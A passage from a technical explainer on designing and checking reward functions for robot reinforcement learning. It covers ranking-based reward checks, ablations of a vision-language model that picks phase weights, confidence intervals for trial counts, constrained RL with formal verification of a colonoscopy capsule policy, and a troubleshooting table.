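The coefficient can be high even when the reward function makes a serious mistake. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would prefer the parked car. Only one of the six pairs among these four options is in the wrong order, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A designer should therefore check which pairs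 disagree as well as the coefficient.

In one study, 11 practitioners had to pick the better of two rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score instead of a person, so it was more consistent than a real expert's would be.

Twelve trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in that small task, but the trajectories have to be varied. If they all come from decent policies, the ranking can't show whether the weights reward cheating. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can be accurate on the data used to test it and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training leads the robot to behaviour outside that data. The designer should therefore include deliberate cheats in the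 ranking, then add trajectories from the trained policy and repeat the check.

The trajectories should also start from the same situations, so that potential-based shaping, which does not change the goal, does not change the coefficient either.

### Isolating the large model's contribution

In the guidewire study, success rose when a vision-language model selected the weights for each phase, but the gain could have come from the weights rather than the model. An experiment with five versions of the system could show which was responsible.

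| Version | How it chooses the weights |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | One carefully tuned set for the whole task |
| Hand-written rule | The position of the tip and the nearby branches determine the phase |
| Small classifier | A small network, trained on the same labelled examples as the large model, names the phase |
| Large model | The vision-language model names the phase |
| Shuffled labels | A program replays the large model's phase labels from unrelated attempts |

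The last four versions share one weight table, with a row of weights for each phase. The designer should tune the table using true phases from the simulator, then freeze it, because tuning it with the large model's labels would favour that model. If tuning the table takes 40 training runs, the fixed weights should also get 40 tuning runs. The policy must receive the same inputs in every version, since phase information could improve its performance regardless of the reward.

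Shuffling the phase labels keeps how often each phase occurs and how long it lasts, but the labels no longer match what the robot is doing. A policy that cannot see the labels then learns from the average weights, as it does whenever the phase is hidden.

If the shuffled version does as well as the large model, the timing of the weight changes does not matter, and the table probably just has better average weights than the baseline. If the hand-written rule does as well as the large model, changing the weights by phase may be useful but does not need a large model. If the large model beats the small classifier, especially on vessels or images unlike the labelled examples, that would be the best evidence that its general knowledge helps.

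Each version needs several training seeds, because even a thousand trials of one trained policy can't show how the next training run will turn out. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten seeds per version, the difference between two versions' average success rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than 9 points could easily be due to chance.

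The same design works for navigation, where the comparison would include one fixed preference vector, a list of vectors for each type of room, and vectors the large model chose for unrelated requests. When the large model chooses the numbers itself, the essential comparison is with a numerical search given the same number of training runs.

### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a few trials is only an estimate. A common way to show its uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its own results. For a success rate p in n trials, the ends of the 95% interval are

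( p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. The table applies it to a generic short test and to the guidewire trials.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Guidewire with the model, coronary, 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| Guidewire without the model, coronary, 22 of 30 | 73% | 56% to 86% |
| Guidewire with the model, all vessels, 89 of 90 | 99% | 94% to nearly 100% |
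| Expert by hand, all vessels, 87 of 90 | 97% | 91% to 99% |

The two coronary intervals do not overlap, so the difference between those two policies is probably real. The intervals for the robot and the expert overlap almost entirely, and the trials provide no good evidence that either is better.

Even a gap that looks large may not show which policy is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with one that succeeded in 11 of 17, and calculates an 11% chance that the second is actually better. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for close comparisons. With 100 trials, a measured success rate of 50% is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is too much to reliably distinguish 60% from 70%. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that this takes about 356 trials per policy.

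Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed because they contain more information than success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scoring but 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing robots on such scores during the trials, so that testing can stop once there is enough evidence.

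Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. If a robot fails 1% of the time, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 470. At the same confidence level, 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

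These calculations assume independent trials. Thirty runs through the same artificial vessel, with the same setup and operator, contain less information than 30 runs through different vessels.

### Why a large safety weight is not a guarantee

If a designer sets an enormous penalty to prevent rare accidents, the reward will still favour driving over staying parked when the risk of a crash is small enough. In the car example, the crash penalty must exceed 90 before staying parked ranks above a policy that crashes on 10% of trips, and it must exceed 990 for a policy that crashes on 1% of trips.

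A larger weight also cannot give the robot a safe option it does not have. In the passage, the careful route returns 80 − 2w and staying still returns 0. For any w between 2 and 40, the robot takes the careful route and touches the wall twice, and above 40 it stays still. No weight gets it through the passage without touching the wall. And if a dangerous situation never comes up in training, the robot cannot learn about it from the penalty.

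Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of steps in contact with the wall, and a maximum average cost d. Training looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within the limit. A common method maximises

average return − λ × (average cost − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it while the cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. Here λ acts as a safety weight, but the algorithm sets it.

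The limit applies to the average, not to each run. If the passage robot may make five contacts on average, it does best by taking the fast route 30% of the time and the careful route 70%:

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5

It meets the limit, but three runs in ten still have 12 contacts.

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, added a second safeguard. They trained a simulated camera capsule to travel through a colon, using both ordinary PPO and a constrained version with a limit of 500 contact steps. That limit allows a lot of contact, though a single collision can last many steps. The average number of contact steps stayed below the limit with constrained PPO and above it with ordinary PPO. Both versions reached the end of all four colon models every time.

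The researchers then used formal verification, which tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. This was practical because their policy network is small. It receives only 16 numbers, the average brightness of each square in a 4 × 4 grid, and chooses among five actions: up, down, left, right or straight ahead. A bright edge usually means the wall is close. Under one rule, the policy must not steer up if the top row has brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares are between 0 and 0.6. Each of the other directions has a similar rule.

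A verification program searches for any input that makes a policy break a rule. If none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including images that were never tested. The table shows how many of 300 selected policies from each method broke each rule.

| Rule | Ordinary PPO | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up towards a bright edge | 300 | 221 |
| Do not steer down towards a bright edge | 246 | 198 |
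| Do not steer left towards a bright edge | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right towards a bright edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obeyed all four rules | 0 | 3 |

Constrained training reduced the violations, but 297 of the 300 policies were still unsafe under at least one rule. The success rate did not reveal this problem. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into a dangerous one.

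The proof covers only the four rules. It does not limit force, and it does not apply when the edge's brightness is 0.7. The capsule moves forward at a constant speed whichever action it chooses, so it can obey every rule and still hit the wall. Corsi and colleagues worked only in simulation and did not test different lighting, fluids or polyps, any of which could change what brightness means. Policies that take whole images as input are much harder to verify.

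If a small policy takes a preference vector as input, a designer could include every permitted vector in the range of inputs that a proof covers. The proof would then hold for any weights the large model chose, as long as a program kept them within that range.

### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises but the task results do not | The weights changed, or an easy term dominates | Plot each term separately, in physical units |
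| The robot barely moves | Penalties outweigh progress | Compare the return for staying still with that of a good run |
| The robot keeps working and never finishes, like the wiping arm | Rewards at each step outweigh the reward for finishing | Calculate the return for continuing until time runs out |
| The robot goes back and forth or in circles | A progress reward can be earned repeatedly | Add up the reward around one loop |
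| The robot succeeds in a strange or rough way | The reward leaves out how to do the task | Watch videos, record peak force and compare rankings with people's |
| A model judge's scores rise but true success does not | The judge accepts failures | Have people review attempts that the judge accepted |
| Performance drops just after a weight change in training | The critic or the stored rewards are out of date | Watch the critic's error and recompute stored rewards |
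| A new weight has no effect | The policy does not take weights as input, the term is rarely active, or the same behaviour is still best | Check the policy's inputs and how often the term applies |
| Results collapse with a new seed or algorithm | The reward is overfit, or the first result was lucky | Retrain with several seeds and a second setup |
| The robot fails in new rooms or vessels | The test cases were too similar to those used for tuning | Test on cases kept aside from the start |
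| Shuffled phase labels work as well as real ones | The gain comes from the average weights | Train with those averages as fixed weights |
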